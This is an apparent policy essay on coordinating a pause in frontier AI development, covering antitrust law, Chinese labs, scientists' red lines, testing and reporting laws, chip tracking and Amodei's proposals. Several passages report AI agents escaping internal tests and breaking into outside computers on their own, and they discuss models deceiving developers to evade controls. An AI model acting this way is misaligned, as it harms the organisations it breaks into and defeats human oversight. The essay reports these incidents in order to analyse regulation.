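The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, have proposed a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models. The labs then study the capability and find ways to control it, and they resume work when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

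In the mildest version, each lab decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure. This raises little legal concern because the labs have made no agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic paused this way in August and September.

In another version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells the labs when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend because the labs promise nothing directly to one another. It is still risky, because one lab's failed test stops a competitor's product, and a court could treat the auditor as the hub through which the labs coordinate.

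A formal agreement among the labs would be the version most likely to hold, but it is also the riskiest, because a court would most readily condemn it as a plain restriction of output.

The features that make a pause between labs credible would also be evidence against them in an antitrust case. Suppose one lab finds that its new model can write dangerous malware and notifies a second lab, which stops work on a similar model. An auditor confirms that the second lab has stopped, and a penalty clause discourages it from secretly starting again. In court, the notice would be a record of competitors discussing what to develop. The auditor's reports would be evidence that they carried out the plan, and the penalty clause would be evidence that they meant to bind each other. Plaintiffs in cartel cases usually have to piece together such evidence from phone records and suspicious prices, but in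 this case they would have it in writing.

Economists explain that cartels survive when members expect the others to detect cheating soon enough and punish it heavily enough. A compute agreement between two countries depends on the same condition. Antitrust law tries to make that condition hard to meet, so it works against a pause among labs for the same reasons it works against price-fixing.

Even a public offer can be risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to suggest terms for ending a price war with his only major rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A cautious lawyer would know of the case, though it is only a loose parallel to Anthropic's offer in June, which was about safety and contained no prices.

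Antitrust law also explains why the labs made progress on outside evaluators but not on the speed of development. Altman was right that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption to let outsiders inspect it, because inspection doesn't reduce a company's output. Common safety standards are also usually easier to defend than output limits. But OpenAI would probably need an exemption to agree with Anthropic on how fast either company may improve its models.

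#### Ways around the problem

The quickest remedy is guidance from the agencies that enforce antitrust law. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left companies with less to rely on. The two agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents have asked them to protect safety cooperation between AI labs. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason. Such guidelines would reassure the labs somewhat, but they wouldn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs.

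A statute would solve more of the problem. If Congress required developers to stop when a model passed a capability threshold, each lab would be following the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI labs because a few large companies could easily use safety as an excuse to keep prices high and newcomers out.

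The Defense Production Act might offer a middle way. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to produce less.

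Resolving the question in American law would settle only part of the matter, because the European Union also forbids agreements that limit "technical development". That phrase describes a pause even more exactly than the Sherman Act does. All these remedies need a government, so labs that wanted to avoid governments would have to either decide individually to pause or break the law.

### The missing Chinese labs

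No Chinese lab is known to have joined any of the 2026 exchanges. Anthropic's June offer required labs in several countries to stop together, which would presumably have included DeepSeek or Alibaba. By September, Amodei had limited coordination between companies to those in democratic countries and left coordination with China to governments. The staff letter calls for an international effort but is addressed only to the US government.

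This weakens any pause among American companies. If Chinese labs are eight months behind American ones and keep their present speed, a slowdown that delayed the American labs by a year would let the Chinese labs reach a dangerous capability four months before them. The American labs could delay by up to eight months without falling behind, but Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. In practice the American lead would shrink by less than this, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. But Amodei's claim that the United States can pace development without losing its lead still depends on China slowing down too, or on export controls widening the gap first.

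Chinese companies have made safety promises before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments under a Chinese industry body. Both sets are voluntary, and neither provides for a joint pause.

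The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also held two secret meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The Chinese participants were scientists and policy experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which compete with the American labs, did not take part.

#### Scientists' red lines

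The best-known unofficial channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists. The meetings work much like the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

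The participants agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its power. None should carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The fifth forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. Most of the signatories were academics, but the chief executive of Zhipu AI also signed.

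At a meeting in Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Their statements provide a shared vocabulary that officials on both sides can use, but official decisions are hard to trace to them. Neither government has adopted the red lines as binding limits.

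OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on their own in July 2026, and the wording of the Beijing statement has made it hard to judge whether that crossed the line, because the answer depends on whether the damage was serious enough. The line on self-improvement is even harder to apply. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but people there still approve the work, so the company hasn't crossed the line as it is written. The statement doesn't specify how much a human has to understand before giving approval.

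## Government measures that help without a treaty

Lab leaders can withdraw this autumn's promises at any time, but a government can turn similar promises into law without a rival's consent. The best measures would reduce risk even if no other country followed, make a later agreement easier to verify, and avoid speeding up the race. These aims can conflict: a secret national project with excellent safeguards might prevent accidents, but rivals couldn't inspect it and would probably hurry to catch up.

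### Outside tests and the power to block a model

Under a testing law, assessors from outside the company examine a model before release. They might check whether it can break into computers on its own or help someone make a biological weapon. If the danger is too great, a regulator can forbid the release.

The European Union has come closest to this. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what was used to train GPT-4. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover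 or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, more than the estimated cost of training Grok 4. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

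Those cases may depend on an exemption for research. The agents escaped during internal tests, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, Europe's power to block a model starts too late to prevent an accident like the one in July.

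#### The United States

No federal law requires outside testing. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September partly overlaps with the European law but has no legal force. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. Each company will have an internal team and then an outside auditor check these controls, and will make a board committee responsible for getting any faults fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a concession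 that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose both. No regulator can fine a company that ignores the results. But the accord explicitly covers training as well as deployment, which the European law does not clearly do.

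The strongest testing proposal in Congress is a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan published on 19 November. It would apply to developers of the most powerful models if they had spent at least $5 billion on AI in the previous 36 months. Assessors would work on site, with access to internal models and staff. If a company failed to correct a serious fault, the Commerce Department could hold a hearing and then order it to act. Companies would choose their own assessors at first, but Commerce would assign them once enough assessors were licensed (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That would eventually remove the weakness that helped Enron, which chose and paid its own auditor.

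The outline's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's Republican co-author has not accepted the changes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects a push for safety laws but can't predict their scope or timing (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

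Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with AI assessors. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify models and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. Registration is a sensible first step, since a testing law won't work without competent testers. The legal protection is riskier, because a developer whose model passed a weak test would have less reason to look for dangers the test missed.

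#### China

China already requires companies to test models before release, mostly for other dangers. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from 2024, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The forbidden content includes calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and false information. The rules exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public.

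This kind of test would not show whether a model could escape from its developer. But the Chinese government has a register, a testing routine and officials who can stop a launch, and it could add questions about hacking or biological weapons to the assessment. The United States has more testing expertise than China's rules require, but it has no comparable legal power to stop a launch.

#### What testing would achieve

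Mandatory tests would reduce risk even if only the United States adopted them, because American labs build most of the best models. The benefit would be much smaller if the law covered only public releases, since a lab could still use a dangerous model internally. Tests would help somewhat with verification, because assessors who work inside a lab can confirm that it has stopped a particular training run. The effect on the race is harder to predict, because blocking the leading company's model would slow that company but give everyone else time to catch up.

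### Duties to report incidents and training runs

Reporting rules let a government learn what is happening, and an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would need that information. The rules don't stop anyone from building or releasing a model. They differ in whom they cover and how quickly companies must report.

| Rule | Developers covered | Deadline for serious incidents | Status in early December 2026 |
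|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Between 2 and 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice | Enforceable since 2 August |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | 15 days | Bill in a House committee |

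The two state laws place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish their safety policies and follow them. New York can fine a company $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, and Anthropic supported all three. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, groups them as laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents.

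A reporting law's definition of an incident can matter more than its deadline. California's law mostly covers events that kill or injure someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an exercise in July and injured nobody, so it is unclear whether California could have required a report.

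The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, has the same gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off an AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July break-in began inside a test, using a model that OpenAI had not released. A better definition would depend on whether the model reached outside computers, regardless of what the developer intended.

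OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the law requires, but the Commission still learned of some cases from the press. EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

#### Notice of large runs

The European law also contains the only widely applicable duty to report large training runs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that a model will reach it. Since developers plan large runs in advance, the notice should often arrive before training ends. The duty applies only to models for the European market, so a lab might avoid it by keeping a model for its own use. The United States had a similar duty to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for less than 15 months,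 until Trump revoked Biden's order.

Such notices prevent few accidents by themselves. They would be much more useful to a later agreement, because inspectors could compare several years of declared runs with each company's chip count and electricity bills. A company with plenty of chips that declared almost no training would have to explain how it had used them. Confidential notices should have little effect on the race. Public ones might speed it up, because a lab that learned of a rival's enormous run could decide to start a larger one.

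### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is, and a location check tests whether the recorded location is correct. The proposal for location checks closest to becoming law is the US Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require that exported advanced chips have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. The Senate bill, as introduced, gave exporters 180 days to add location checks and required them to report any chip that had been diverted or tampered with, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. In March 2026, a House committee approved its version of the bill by 42 votes to 0.

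On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, along with new export bans. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The defence bill still needed a final vote and Trump's signature.

The usual way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a message. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip that is supposedly in southern Malaysia, and a signed reply comes back in 10 milliseconds. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have been busy. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms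 Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that engineers have demonstrated the technique on H100s.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install Nvidia software that can show American auditors where the chips are. Nvidia and other companies had previously called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. Nvidia's plan makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though auditors would be relying on software from a company that profits from the sales they are checking.

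The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that every added feature gives attackers another way in. The danger depends on the design, since a feature that only signs a timed reply would give an attacker less to exploit than one that could switch the chip off remotely. To protect the American chip industry, former congressman Todd Tiahrt wants Congress to keep such measures out of the defence bill (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

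By themselves, location checks reduce risk modestly by making smuggling harder. They could also lead to more compute abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that officials could approve more exports if they knew where the chips went. More chips in friendly countries would not necessarily speed up the race between the United States and China, but they could if Chinese companies managed to rent them.

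The act would help the US government track only chips that leave the country, but most of the world's AI compute is inside the United States, and China would certainly ask about it when negotiating any later agreement. A register of American data centres would fill this gap, and Congress could set one up without sharing its contents until China offered something comparable.

Informants can help keep such records accurate. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). A similar reward for reporting undeclared data centres would be cheap, but the Soviet weapons programme suggests that it would not work reliably.

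### Protecting models from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need the chips used to train it, so theft undermines both export controls and any limit on training. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. RAND has described five levels of security for model weights, from one that stops amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable governments. A law could require higher levels as models become more dangerous.

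Existing laws are vaguer than this. The EU requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the data centres that hold them. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, which lets outsiders criticise a weak plan but doesn't set a minimum standard. Amodei proposed in June that advanced developers should have to meet strong security standards and regularly hire people to try to break in. His own company, Anthropic, recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Many were probably minor, but few companies have thought about security as much as Anthropic, so others may have as many problems left to find.

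Better security for model weights reduces risk whatever other countries do, because criminals may try to steal them too. It may also make inspections easier to accept, since a company that stores its weights in a sealed system can let an inspector into the building with less fear of theft. Better security could either slow the AI race or speed it up. A secure lead gives the leader less reason to rush, but a rival that can no longer steal models may spend more on building its own.

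### Paying for verification research

Methods for checking an agreement need funding more than new laws. Power sensors still need to be tested on many chips at once, and the device for hashing a data centre's traffic has not been built. The July staff letter asked the US government to support this work, but the government has not announced a large programme for it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, is the body that could most readily run trials of power meters. A House bill would give it wide duties in testing and standards and, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Each year's funding would be about a fifth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Even 5% of the budget, or $5 million a year, would pay for larger power-meter trials than any published so far.

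The Cold War provides a good precedent. In 1959 the United States began a research programme called Vela Uniform to learn how to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. The programme paid for about 120 standard earthquake-monitoring stations in some 60 countries. The work came too late for the 1963 treaty to cover underground tests, but in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of those tests, partly because seismologists could by then estimate a test's size from far away. The stations also gave geologists some of their best evidence that the continents move.

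Verification research does little to reduce risk until governments use it. It also has almost no effect on the AI race, because verification tools such as power meters don't help anyone train a better model.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has combined many of these measures in two essays. In June he proposed that the government regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check models above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

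His second essay, published on 30 November, asks for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block training and internal use as well as sales.
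3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model may not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators stop models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fifth principle is Amodei's alternative to a compute cap. It has the same testing problems as any capability limit, and he proposes no actual thresholds.

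Anthropic already makes its new frontier models wait 14 days before they can help with research on later ones. The proposed legal minimum is four to six times as long. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and suspended the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so it has not yet followed Anthropic's example.

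#### Objections from both sides

Critics see a commercial motive behind the proposed rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the rules would depend on a network of safety organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that they would favour companies with many lawyers, letting incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors. He also thinks Amodei has said far too little about how to control the officials who would hold a kill switch.

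The complaint that regulation shuts out competitors is weaker against the proposals described here, because their thresholds exempt small companies. A start-up that spends $50 million a year on AI would face none of the FRONTIER Act's on-site assessments. It would bear those costs only once it was large enough to compete at the frontier, when it could afford them. But incumbents could still gain if regulators copied their existing procedures and a newcomer with a different method had to adopt them. The worry that auditors would be too friendly to the companies they assess is more serious, and having the government assign assessors would partly address it.

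A draft bill that Anthropic has privately given to members of Congress supports some of the suspicion. Under the bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Under those terms, officials could not have taken Fable and Mythos offline with a letter, as they did in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, where he says federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

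Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would have much force. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company required to write risk reports could easily comply without taking them seriously. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy that it actually follows. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

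The most common objection to a 90-day wait for each new generation of models is that the United States would lose its lead. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait delayed the next generation by the full 90 days, that lead would disappear after two to four generations. The actual delay should be much shorter, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. Amodei proposes combining the wait with tighter export controls, which is a reasonable way to keep the lead but would make Beijing more suspicious of American talk about safety.

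### A release block and a chip register compared

Two American measures, a power to block dangerous models and a register of all AI chips in the country, illustrate the trade-offs most clearly. Suppose ten frontier models appear in a year, eight American and two Chinese, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If testing models and blocking the dangerous ones halves the risk from each American model, the total falls to 5.8%, even if China changes nothing.

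The benefit depends on how competitors respond. If delays in America let Chinese developers build six frontier models instead of two, the chance of a disaster goes back up to 9.6%. These numbers are invented, and a few blocked releases would probably not triple China's output, but the example shows why a testing law works best when the tests are quick and rivals are well behind.

A chip register would be useful for verification. Developers typically stop using a chip for frontier models about four years after its release, so if registration of new chips began in January 2027, the list would cover most American chips useful for frontier training by about 2031. Inspectors could then check a random sample from that list instead of starting from outsiders' incomplete records. The register would not change the 9.6%, because it doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model. It would also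 barely affect the race, since filling in a form takes a company very little time.

The register would mainly help China check the United States, so the US government would want China to keep one too before letting inspectors see the American register. A government that expects no agreement for years would benefit more from testing at first. But it could introduce tests at any time, while a register started in 2030 would lack records of three years of sales.
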